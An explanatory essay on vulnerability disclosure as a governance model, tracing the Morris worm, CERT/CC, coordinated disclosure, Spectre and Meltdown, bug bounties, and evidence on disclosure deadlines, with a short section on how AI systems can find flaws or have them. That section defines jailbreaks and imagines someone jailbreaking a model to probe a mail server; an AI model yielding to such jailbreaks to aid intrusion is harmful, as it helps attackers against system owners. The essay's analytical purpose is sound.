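# Vulnerability disclosure and information sharing as governance models for technology risk, from cybersecurity to advanced AI

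## What problem do disclosure and information sharing solve?

Vulnerability disclosure is the reporting of security weaknesses in computer systems to the people who can fix them or the people they endanger. Information sharing is the exchange of warnings, fixes and accounts of attacks among organisations that face the same threats. Both practices developed because nobody runs the internet as a whole. Companies, universities, government agencies and volunteers each hold part of the knowledge needed for defence. Since the late 1980s, prompted largely by a computer worm, they have built routines for passing it on. Some people who work on the governance of advanced AI now hope to borrow those routines.

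### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers and served mainly researchers. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine with no help from a user. This one exploited flaws in two utility programs for the Unix operating system, guessed weak passwords, and used a convenience feature that let machines on a local network skip password checks for one another. According to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor of the US Congress, the first reports came from several sites at nine in the evening, and the worm had infected thousands of machines by early morning.

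The worm infected the same machines over and over until its copies left no capacity for other work, though it deleted no files and stole no data. In *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who helped to organise the response, traces most of this to the worm's design, in which one copy in seven never checked whether another was already running.

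The usual figure for the worm's reach, 6,000 computers, is based on a guess. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) report in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that two of their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told a television crew that the worm had infected perhaps a tenth of MIT's 2,000 machines, and reporters applied that fraction to the whole internet. GAO reported that a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections. Spafford put the share below 5 per cent, or fewer than 3,000 machines. These lower estimates are more believable, but nobody made an official count, partly because no organisation had that job.

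No organisation was responsible for taking reports about the Morris worm. At 3:34 on the first morning, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted an anonymous warning with three steps for stopping it. One mail relay held the message for twenty hours, and it took about 26 hours to reach MIT, which Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security* notes is three miles away. Spafford reports that a programmer at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out one of the worm's routes by about eight that morning, but his colleagues didn't read his message for more than twelve hours. Spafford could not at first read Berkeley's warning because the worm had overloaded the machines at Purdue. Many sites disconnected from the network, which kept out both the worm and the fixes. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no Unix expert on site, and staff there received conflicting fixes and could not tell which ones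 worked or who had written them, according to the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988).

Personal connections did work. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and a few other places knew and trusted one another, stayed in touch by telephone and mail, and cleared the worm from most sites within two days. Participants at a post-mortem meeting on 8 November credited this "old boy network" and asked for something more robust, a centre that site managers could contact at any hour to report problems and get solutions.

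Claims Journal (2015) reports that on 14 November Craig Fields of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and the two agreed to start a response team in Pittsburgh. It adds that DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 6 December and that the first emergency call came that night. Spafford instead attributes the team's creation to a separate break-in on 29 November, which led the military to cut its network off from the research network. A memorandum that defense officials were clearing by telephone on 18 November supports the earlier date, because it already mentioned the prototype in Pittsburgh, though the break-in may have hurried the announcement.

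The new team had five people at its hub, the CERT Coordination Center, and more than a hundred specialists on call. GAO noted that it had no authority and could only make recommendations. DARPA (1988) justified the design by the variety of machines on the network, because no single organisation could keep enough expertise in house to respond alone. William Scherlis, one of two DARPA scientists who had led the agency's response to the worm, later told Communications of the ACM that the founders also wanted a place where institutions could safely share information they would not make public. The CERT Coordination Center became the model for coordinators, third parties that pass reports between those who discover flaws and the vendors affected.

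According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Morris was the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and received a fine, probation and community service.

### Vulnerability, exploit, patch, zero-day

One way the worm got into machines was through *finger*, a small service that let a user on one computer look up, say, the telephone number of a user on another. Its programmers set aside a fixed amount of memory for the incoming request but did not check that the request would fit, so a request that was too long overwrote other data. The missing check was a vulnerability, a weakness in software, hardware or a protocol that an attacker can use to break its security. The worm carried an exploit, which is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. This exploit was an overlong request written so that the overwritten data made the machine run the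 worm's own commands. The repair, or patch, added the missing check.

No patch for finger was available on the night of the attack, so the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that its vendor has not yet fixed, often because the vendor does not know of it. Berkeley, which distributed the affected version of Unix, posted a patch within two days, and the computer maker Sun Microsystems reportedly took five. Users told GAO that more than a month after the attack, several other vendors still had no patch. The flaw was still a zero-day for those vendors' customers, although by then any interested attacker could read about it.

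A patch protects only the people who install it, and the time between its release and its installation is called the patch gap. In October 1988, Berkeley sent out a patch for a different flaw, in a file-transfer program. In November and December, intruders used that flaw to enter machines at Lawrence Livermore and at the Mitre Corporation, a research contractor. Mitre had patched many of its computers but not the one the intruders found. Livermore had patched its Berkeley systems but was waiting for a patch from another vendor, whose software it could not fix itself because it did not have the source code.

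### Scattered knowledge

In each of these episodes, somebody knew enough to prevent the harm, but that person was seldom able to act. The finder, whoever discovers a flaw, usually cannot change the product. The vendor or maintainer can, but may not know about the flaw or even who its customers are. Users know which machines they depend on but rarely know what is wrong with them. Attackers know what they have found and have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

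Closing these gaps can be difficult and expensive, as it was for vendors in 1988. Officials of one large company told GAO that a single flaw could require about twelve different patches, one for each combination of hardware and software version. Each patch needed testing in case it opened a new hole, and sending one to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. Some vendors preferred to wait for the next regular release, which could be six to nine months away.

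Publicly shared fixes can also help attackers, because a fix shows a careful reader where the vulnerability was. Berkeley sent its fixes out over public networks and bulletin boards, and GAO described the result as a race between intruders and the managers who had to apply the patch. The people who analyzed the worm faced the same problem within days. The Department of Defense papers record that the MIT group had a preliminary reconstruction of the worm's source code by 5 November but withheld it because many systems were still unpatched and the code exposed specific vulnerabilities.

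Withholding information also did harm. Berkeley's first patch fixed the flaw in the mail program but not the one in finger. People at several sites, including Berkeley and MIT, knew for more than twelve hours that the patch was not enough but did not publicise it. At Purdue, the worm reinfected patched machines. Spafford concluded that restricting detailed knowledge would not stop a determined attacker and would shrink the pool of people able to help. That is a fair reading of an episode in which outsiders did most of the repair work, but it does not settle how soon to share a particular detail, or with whom.

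### Why the market does not fix it

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argued that buyers mostly cannot punish careless vendors. People often credit the paper with starting the economics of security, as Anderson later noted in *Security Economics*. Its argument begins with cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud. Countries differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Anderson's general claim that trouble is likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when protection fails.

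With software, the vendor is able to protect and the user suffers. To explain why users do not simply pay for something better, Anderson borrowed the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Take 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and suppose that only the sellers can tell them apart. A buyer who picks blindly expects a car worth

½ × $3,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $2,000

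and will offer no more than that. No owner of a good car sells at $2,000, so only lemons come to market; buyers notice, and the price drops to $1,000. A software buyer is in much the same position, able to compare features and prices but not to see whether a programmer remembered to check the length of a request. A vendor that takes the extra trouble cannot charge for it.

It also loses time, which may be worse. Programs grow more valuable as more people use them, and switching is expensive, so the firm that gets in early tends to keep the market. Anderson called it rational in such markets to follow the philosophy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Part of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. Anderson and Moore compare insecure machines on a network to air pollution, because the machines' owners do not bear the full consequences of connecting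 them.

*Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a Financial Cryptography blog post, objects that the lemons model needs informed sellers, whereas sellers of security know as little as buyers. It cites survey research by the consultancy Forrester, in which nearly every company rated its own security controls as equally effective although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. That is good evidence of ignorance among companies that use security products, but not direct evidence about vendors. The disagreement matters less for disclosure than it seems to, because an outside report informs vendors who do not know about their flaws, and the prospect of publication gives vendors who know but have delayed a repair a reason to complete it.

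Even a well-intentioned vendor is unlikely to find the particular bug that an attacker finds. Anderson illustrates this with a large product containing a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing, so testers find about one bug every thousand hours. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours a year finds about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only about 1 per cent. (The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, ten times what its assumptions yield; the corrected figures make the defender's position worse.) Anderson acknowledges that perhaps only one bug in a hundred matters for security, in which case the attacker needs a hundred helpers, and that a single improvement can sometimes remove a whole class of flaws.

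The calculation assumes that people find bugs at random. If some flaws are easier for everyone to find, attackers and defenders will find the same ones more often, and a fix will more often remove a flaw that an attacker had already found. Much of the later argument about disclosure depends on how often that happens. Under either assumption, a defender benefits from hearing from as many outside finders as possible.

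### Four models

Security specialists have developed four broad ways to share knowledge with the people who can use it without revealing too much to attackers.

Shared standards give everyone the same names, scores and rules, so two organisations can tell whether they are discussing the same flaw and how urgent it is. The staff at Los Alamos had no such standards and no way to rank the several conflicting fixes they had.

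Coordinated vulnerability disclosure handles one flaw at a time. The finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and the details are published later, usually by a deadline.

Sharing bodies handle the more regular exchange of information about threats, attacks and defences among organisations that may be commercial rivals. Some serve a single industry, such as the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). These bodies depend on trust. Scherlis, quoted in Communications of the ACM, thinks many such teams are better than one because nobody would trust a single team enough.

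Open research is the most public approach. Cryptographers publish their designs and invite others to publish attacks on them. They do this because they believe a system is in danger if its safety depends on attackers not knowing how it works, a view that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883.

### Where AI comes in

Artificial intelligence affects these arrangements in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, an AI system can be a finder. Given the source code of something like the finger service, it may detect the missing check. The flaw is an ordinary software vulnerability, so the vendor is whoever maintains the program and the remedy is a patch. In this role, AI changes how many flaws are found, how quickly, and who can find them.

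An AI system can also have flaws itself. A flaw here means a condition or behaviour that breaches a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. A model may also have a dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computers, even if its software has no defect. Concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. How a model reaches its users also matters. A developer can change a model for everyone at once if it runs the model on its own computers, but it cannot recall or update every copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

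Both roles can occur in one incident. Suppose someone jailbreaks a model and then uses it to search a company's mail server for vulnerabilities. The jailbreak is a flaw in the model, so the model's developers need to hear about it. The people who maintain the server's software need to hear about the vulnerabilities in the server, which are of the familiar kind.

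## How does a flaw get from its finder to a public fix?

After the Morris worm, DARPA set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which gave finders somewhere to report flaws. For several years, CERT/CC generally published an advisory only once a fix existed, and vendors had no deadline for producing one, so finders could not count on a report leading to a fix or an advisory. flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, a security blogger's recollection, describes disclosure in 1992 as very controversial and the flaws the blogger found as closely held secrets.

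In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where subscribers posted detailed descriptions of flaws, often with working exploits. Publishing all the details of a flaw immediately, whether or not a fix exists, came to be called full disclosure. Administrators could now read the same information as intruders, and public reports put pressure on vendors that had ignored private ones.

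Written policies followed around 2000. A researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy gave vendors five working days to answer a report and expected finders to stay quiet as long as the vendor kept in touch. In October 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish flaws 45 days after the first report, even if the vendor had no fix.

Microsoft and other vendors called private reporting "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible. In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it, and the quarrel that followed was partly about the word "responsible". The next month Microsoft adopted the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" (CVD). It still wanted finders to wait for a fix, but it accepted earlier publication if attacks had begun. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability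 disclosure process for open source projects* justifies the newer term on practical grounds, because finders have their own interests and the two sides have to work together.

Two international standards describe the vendor's part. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and issuing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, covers the work inside the company, from checking a report to releasing a fix.

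### Full disclosure and secrecy

Supporters of full disclosure argue that an attacker may already know about the flaw. If so, silence mainly helps the attacker, while a warning lets users switch off the vulnerable service or watch it closely. Supporters also expect publication to put pressure on vendors. Netragard's *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure*, a blog post by a company that sells security testing, says businesses have left reported flaws unfixed for months and sometimes years. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) adds that the danger lies in the flaw itself rather than in any particular attack, and that publishing flaws leads to better designs.

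Most users can do little with a warning. A hospital cannot simply turn off its patient records system, and a household may not know that it owns the product. Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) that announcing a problem without offering a defence increases the attackers' advantage. This argument is convincing when few attackers know of the flaw, but much weaker once attacks are under way.

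The case for secrecy rests on the opposite assumption, that nobody else will find the flaw soon. If so, attackers would learn of it only from an announcement, so the vendor should fix it in a routine update without mentioning it. But a fix can reveal the flaw, as with Berkeley's patches in 1988, and *Vulnerability embargos are dead* (Jericho, 2026) notes that this is true even of fixes released silently. Users may also put off an update if they don't know it matters, and a vendor that can count on the flaw staying unpublicized has little reason to fix it.

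CVD combines parts of both positions by keeping the flaw secret while the vendor works on a fix, but only for a limited time. Whether deadlines make users safer is a separate, empirical question.

### One report, step by step

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into phases adapted from ISO/IEC 30111. Suppose a student notices that the settings page of her home router opens without the password. She records the model, the software version and the steps she took, and looks for someone to tell.

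The private report can fail immediately, because the manufacturer may list no address for security reports, may not answer, or may reply through its lawyers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who find flaws in AI systems still have this difficulty. A coordinator can find the right person and forward the report, without the student's name if she prefers. CERT/CC's *CVD in a nutshell* advises recipients to assume that anyone who takes the trouble to report a flaw probably means well.

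The manufacturer's staff then triage the report by trying to reproduce the problem and deciding how urgent it is. They may be overloaded, or they may insist that the page is meant to work that way. A vague report is easier to dismiss. CERT/CC lists an inexperienced finder and disputes between the parties among the reasons to call in a coordinator, who can test the flaw independently and explain why it matters.

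Engineers then look for the cause and prepare a fix. If the faulty code came from a supplier, the manufacturer may have to wait for the supplier, and other companies that sell routers with the same code need to know too. The coordinator can contact them all and negotiate a common publication date. It can also remind slow vendors that it will eventually publish the flaw.

Before publication, the flaw gets a CVE number so that everyone can call it by the same name. Usually the vendor assigns or requests the number, but a coordinator can do so if the vendor denies that the flaw exists. The vendor also writes an advisory that lists the affected versions, the severity, the fix and any temporary protection. Vendors are tempted to play down the flaw in the advisory, but CERT/CC can publish its own note. On the agreed day, the vendor releases the patch and the advisory together. The student may publish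 her technical account that day or wait a few weeks.

The patch gap that follows may last only days if the manufacturer can update its devices automatically. If each owner has to log in and press a button, many never will, and a coordinator can do little beyond alerting internet providers and national response teams. The steps do not always run in this order. An attack may force early publication, or a supplier that hears of the flaw late may have to repeat the triage.

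### Telling skill from luck

Vendors often point to flaws that they fixed before anyone attacked them. Some of those flaws would have caused no trouble anyway, so a count of good outcomes does not show how well the process works. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, built a model to allow for this. It has six events:

- V: the vendor becomes aware of the flaw
- F: a fix is ready
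- D: users have deployed the fix
- P: the public becomes aware of the flaw
- X: an exploit becomes public
- A: attacks take place

Six events can occur in 6! = 720 orders. However, a vendor cannot fix a flaw it does not know about, and users cannot deploy a fix that does not exist, so V must precede F and F must precede D. Only one of the 3! = 6 orders of those three events satisfies this, which leaves 720 / 6 = 120 sequences. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* applies two further rules. The first assumes that vendors know at least as much as the public, so if P happens before V, V must follow immediately. The second is that if X happens before P, P must follow immediately, because a public exploit also informs the public. These rules reduce the total to 70 sequences.

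CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* sets out twelve preferences about which of two events should happen first. Nine are that vendor awareness, a ready fix and a deployed fix should each come before public awareness, a public exploit and attacks. Two more are that public awareness should come before a public exploit and before attacks, because users often have to act to install a fix. The twelfth, which is not advice to publish exploits, is that a public exploit should come before attacks, because attackers have a greater advantage when they use an exploit that defenders have not seen.

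The best sequence is V, F, D, P, X, A, which satisfies all twelve. A company that runs its own web service might achieve it by repairing the service before telling anyone. A vendor whose customers must install the patch themselves will more often get V, F, P, D, X, A, which satisfies eleven. The worst sequence is A, X, P, V, F, D, which satisfies none. In that case, criminals use the flaw and their exploit becomes public before the vendor learns of the flaw and starts work on a fix.

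To estimate luck, the model treats every event that could happen next as equally likely. At the start there are four, V, P, X and A. The worst sequence needs A to come first (a chance of 1/4) and then X out of the three events now possible (1/3). The rules fix everything after that, so its probability is

1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, or about 8.3 per cent.

The best sequence has to beat the odds at five points:

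1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/384, or about 0.26 per cent.

On luck alone, the worst outcome is 32 times as likely as the best. Some individual preferences are much easier to satisfy, such as the vendor learning of the flaw before attacks begin. Attacks can precede vendor awareness only if they are the first event, because publicity or a public exploit would alert the vendor immediately. By chance, the vendor therefore learns first in three cases out of four. As CERT/CC's *Discriminating Skill and Luck in Observations* notes, a vendor that manages this for seven flaws in ten is doing no better than chance.

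The model measures skill as the share of the possible improvement over luck that a vendor achieves:

skill = (observed frequency − chance frequency) / (1 − chance frequency)

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative score is worse. In *Observing CVD in the Wild*, CERT/CC applied this to 2,694 flaws that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020. For 2,610 of them, or 96.9 per cent, the fix was ready before the public knew. Chance would give 11.1 per cent, so the score is (0.969 − 0.111) / (1 − 0.111), or about 0.965. (CERT/CC gives an overall figure of 0.969, which is the unadjusted share.)

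This is a very good result, but calling it "skill" is generous. CERT/CC acknowledges that the term covers all departures from the baseline, including those caused by a shortage of attackers. The baseline itself assumes that events are equally likely. Microsoft is also a rich company with a mature security team.

Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, applied the model to flaws that attackers had tried to use. They ran about 300 cloud servers at a time for two years, recorded the attacks, and identified 63 such flaws, all newly published, from 40 vendors. The average skill score was 0.37. A deployed fix preceded attacks for 56 per cent of the flaws, compared with 19 per cent expected by chance. A "fix" here means a rule that lets a network security system recognise the attack, and the calculation assumes that customers install each rule immediately, so the figures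 do not show how quickly anyone patched software. Because the sample contains only flaws that attracted attacks, it was bound to score lower than Microsoft's full list.

The model includes the order of events but not the time between them, so a rule that arrives slightly late counts the same as one that arrives very late. Many rules arrived only a few days after the first attack, and Pauley and colleagues found that 95 per cent of the attack traffic came when a rule was already available. They also found that the companies that write these rules seldom had advance notice. Only eight of the 63 flaws had a rule before publication, and in five of those cases an affiliate of the rules' publisher had found the flaw. If rules that appeared within 30 days had been ready on publication day, fixes would have preceded attacks for 65 per cent of the flaws. Including a few more defenders in the embargo,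 the agreed period of secrecy, could therefore help noticeably, provided they keep the secret.

### Spectre and Meltdown

The choice of whom to tell became a public dispute in 2018, when researchers revealed flaws in most of the world's processors. A modern processor saves time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can time later operations to infer what the processor read, including passwords and encryption keys. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) reported that billions of devices contained vulnerable chips from Intel, AMD and ARM.

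Several groups found the flaws independently. One finder was Jann Horn of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products. On 1 June 2017, he reported three variants to the three chip companies, two of which became known as Spectre and the third as Meltdown (Horn, 2018). Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, but it extended the embargo to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies.

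Intel (2018) told Congress that after a core group developed mitigations, it informed certain computer makers and cloud providers so that they could test and install them. Communication was poor even within this group. Project Zero told the chip makers by email that it had not informed the rest of Google and that they should tell whoever needed to know. They missed that line, and Google's incident response team heard nothing for 45 days, according to TechTarget's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018).

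The developers of Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the internet, fared worse. *Linux Kernel Developer Criticizes Intel for Meltdown, Spectre Response* (Kerner, 2018) reports a talk by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of Linux. He said that some of the developers first heard rumours of the flaws on 25 October. Intel then dealt separately with three companies that distribute Linux, SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical, and forbade them to share information with each other until the last week of December. Each produced a different solution. Intel left out Oracle and the volunteer-run Debian project. Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry* reports that the developers of FreeBSD, another open-source system, learned of the flaws in late December and could not estimate when their patches would be ready.

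Governments were not told early either. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that none of seven large companies told CERT/CC or US-CERT, the US government's response team, before the flaws were made public. At a Senate hearing in July 2018, Senator Bill Nelson complained that Intel had notified Chinese customers before it notified the US government, Bay News 9 (2018) reported.

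The embargo broke because Linux developers work in public. Their patches reorganised how the system handles memory and slowed it down, and the stated purpose did not explain the urgency. One observer, quoted by Willison (2018), thought they looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". After press reports, Google (2018) published on 3 January, six days early, because it judged that the speculation was raising the risk of attacks.

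Intel argued that telling more companies would have increased the risk of a leak without speeding up the mitigations. This is hard to reconcile with the Linux developers' account, in which people who could have worked on one repair spent weeks building several. The argument is stronger for governments, which could not repair the chips and might have used the flaws themselves. Manion favoured telling more people, including governments, and reported only a few leaks from organisations that CERT/CC had notified in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years. Manion was not a neutral witness, because CERT/CC was one of the bodies left out, but the record is substantial. Microsoft's programme for informing governments gives five days' notice, which would have come too late here because the flaws became public six days before the planned date.

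Manion nevertheless called the process "reasonably successful". The large vendors, some of them competitors, had protected many users by January, and Intel knew of no attacks before publication. But the updates were hurried. Some of Intel's updates made computers unstable, one from Microsoft stopped certain machines with AMD chips from starting, and the first Meltdown patch for Windows 7 let any user read the memory it was supposed to protect. Intel gave Linux developers proper notice of a related flaw later in 2018. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reported that Senator John Thune, the committee's chairman, wanted a different approach but preferred that the industry adopt one without legislation.

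Better coordination could not have produced a complete repair. Operating systems could largely block Meltdown by keeping their own memory out of reach of ordinary programs, though this slowed some tasks. Spectre is harder to block because the attacker misleads the processor's guessing while it runs a program entitled to see the secret, and much of the chip's speed comes from that guessing. Vendors can change some of a processor's behaviour through microcode, its built-in instructions, but they cannot rebuild chips already sold. Mcilroy, Sevcik and Tebbi (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, concluded that no known software measure fully protects secrets from hostile code running within the same program. New variants have continued to appear, including a new class described in *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (2025), and *dfence* (2026) was still proposing defences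 against the original kind of Spectre more than eight years after that attack was published. In Householder and Spring's model, F (fix ready) never fully occurred for the older chips.

### Bounties and the law

A finder who follows all these steps may spend weeks on them and receive only thanks. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which gives people another reason to look for them and tell the vendor. Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, started one in 1995, and the practice spread in the 2010s as companies such as HackerOne began to run programmes for others. In the US Defense Department's first bounty programme, in 2016, more than 1,400 people registered and 138 reports qualified for payment. The programme cost about $150,000, roughly half of it in rewards.

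Bug bounties normally pay only the first person who reports a flaw, and the sponsor decides which products are covered and how much a flaw is worth. Someone has to read every submission, including the worthless ones, so a vendor that cannot fix the flaws it already knows about gains little from buying more. Private programmes often forbid participants from ever discussing what they find. This can turn a bounty into a payment for silence and remove the pressure that publication puts on the vendor.

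Bounties also offer some legal protection, because they give outsiders permission to test. Without permission, a researcher in the United States risks breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which a court convicted Robert Morris. The law prohibits unauthorised access to a computer, makes no exception for good motives, and allows companies to sue. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened a group of researchers under the Act after one of them published an exploit for the company's software. It withdrew the threat after a public outcry, but Netragard, whose founder belonged to the group, argues that such episodes discouraged people from reporting flaws.

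Protection has improved since then. In 2017 the Justice Department published guidelines for organisations setting up disclosure programmes. Many programmes now include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the programme's rules. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that a person who is entitled to see information does not violate the Act merely by viewing it for an improper purpose.

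In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to make the product or its users safer. Someone who finds a flaw in order to extort money from the owner does not qualify. The policy lowers the risk of prosecution, but it is an instruction to prosecutors that a later administration can withdraw. It also does not prevent charges under state law or a lawsuit by the vendor.

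Some European countries have since written protection into law. Belgium did so in 2023 for researchers who do no more than they need to demonstrate a flaw and promptly report it to both the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. Portugal followed in December 2025, with conditions that include seeking no financial gain beyond normal professional pay. These laws give firmer protection than a prosecutor's policy, but they can restrict what finders do next. In Belgium, a researcher needs the centre's agreement before publishing to keep the protection, so the state, rather than the finder, decides whether to pressure a slow vendor by going public.

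## Do disclosure deadlines make users safer?

Finders set deadlines to make vendors fix flaws faster, but if a vendor misses one, the finder publishes the flaw and attackers learn of it before users can repair it. Researchers have measured the effect on vendors fairly well. They know less about the attacks that follow publication, and least about how often attackers would have found the flaws on their own.

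### Why vendors patch late

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a vendor that decides when to release a patch and a public body, such as CERT/CC, that decides how long to keep the flaw secret. Releasing a patch sooner costs the vendor more, because engineers have to drop other work, but it reduces users' losses by giving attackers less time to find and use the flaw. The vendor pays all the engineering costs but bears only part of its users' losses, for instance through damage to its reputation, so it tends to release the patch later than would be best for society.

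A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that preparing a patch in *t* days costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by *t*, so a 60-day patch costs $60,000 and a 120-day patch costs $30,000. While the flaw is secret and unpatched, users lose an average of $1,000 a day, and the vendor bears a quarter of that. The total cost to everyone is

3,600,000 / t + 1,000t

which is lowest at 60 days, when it comes to $120,000. The vendor looks only at its own costs,

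3,600,000 / t + 250t

which are lowest at 120 days. By then the total cost to everyone is $150,000.

Now suppose a coordinator will publish the flaw on day 60, and that publication raises users' losses to $10,000 a day, of which the vendor bears $2,500. Waiting one more day would save the vendor about $1,000 in engineering and cost it $2,500, so the vendor releases the patch on day 60. If the deadline is day 30 instead, an extra day at that point still saves the vendor nearly $4,000, which is more than the $2,500 it would lose, so it lets the deadline pass and releases the patch around day 38. Users spend eight days exposed to a published flaw, and the total cost rises to about $204,000, which is higher than with no deadline.

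In the full model, Arora and colleagues found that the public body should usually allow less time than the vendor would choose, and that the patch sometimes arrives exactly on the deadline. More time did not always produce a better patch. The model also supports shorter deadlines when some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a feature. These results depend on the vendor believing the threat to publish, because a vendor that expects an extension will keep to its own schedule. Choosing an actual number of days would also require estimates of users' losses before and after publication, which are hard to make.

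### How much faster vendors work

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) tested how public disclosure affects vendors in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the site that hosted Bugtraq, and estimated a vendor's chance of releasing an outstanding patch at any given moment. Once a flaw became public, that chance rose to nearly two and a half times its previous level. For example, if a vendor had a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch each day, half of its patches would take more than about 69 days, compared with about 27 days at 2.5 per cent. Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source vendors were quicker than others.

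This is good evidence that publicity speeds up repairs, but finders do not choose publication dates at random. Some may publish because they know a patch is nearly ready, which would exaggerate the effect, while others publish because a vendor is stalling, which would hide some of it. The result also concerns flaws that were already public, whereas a deadline is meant to prompt a fix before publication.

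In 2014, Google formed Project Zero, the team that later reported Spectre and Meltdown, and the team gave vendors a 90-day disclosure deadline. Google's researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date, and Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took more than six months and that some never came. Google (2015) reported that vendors had met the new deadline for 85 per cent of the first 154 flaws they fixed, and for 95 per cent of the 73 of those that the team had reported since October 2014.

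Later figures look even better, partly because Google relaxed the rule. In February 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had scheduled a patch, because some deadlines had fallen just before a vendor's monthly release. Of the 1,927 flaws that Project Zero counted from then until July 2025, vendors fixed 96.9 per cent before the team published them. They fixed 1,629, or about 85 per cent, without using the grace period.

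Schoen (2022), a member of the team, published how long vendors took to fix the flaws it reported. The average was 67 days for flaws reported in 2019, 54 for 2020 and 52 for 2021. Over the three years, Linux developers averaged 25 days, Google 44, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Oracle averaged 109, but on only seven flaws. Microsoft released 19 per cent of its fixes during the grace period. Schoen suspects this is because Microsoft releases fixes monthly, though a vendor that prefers to use all the time available would produce a similar pattern.

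The team's choice of targets also changed from year to year. If the mix of vendors had stayed as it was in 2019, the average would still have fallen from 67 days to 53 by 2021. But about two thirds of that drop comes from a catch-all group of more than 40 vendors and projects, whose average fell from 63 days to 29. Schoen warns that the researchers may have moved on to different products within this group. For Apple and Microsoft, which received almost half of the reports, the average fell by only seven and nine days respectively.

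A change in Project Zero's policy in 2020 provided a rough experiment. The team had usually published a flaw soon after its vendor fixed it. Willis (2020) announced that it would now wait until day 90 even if the vendor had a fix on day 20, so a vendor that worked quickly would give its users more time to install the patch before attackers could read the details. A year later, Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how long vendors took to fix flaws. Schoen's overall average did fall that year, but Microsoft's rose by two days, and the samples for the other vendors are small. Vendors seem to respond more to the deadline for a patch than to a reward for finishing early.

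Even if these figures reflect a real improvement, deadlines could leave users worse off by drawing engineers away from more dangerous flaws. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline. It argues that if more finders set deadlines, vendors would have to invest enough to fix everything important on time. That is plausible for Apple or Microsoft, but less so for a volunteer maintainer. Project Zero's figures cover only its own reports, so they cannot show whether fixes for other flaws are delayed.

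### What attackers do after publication

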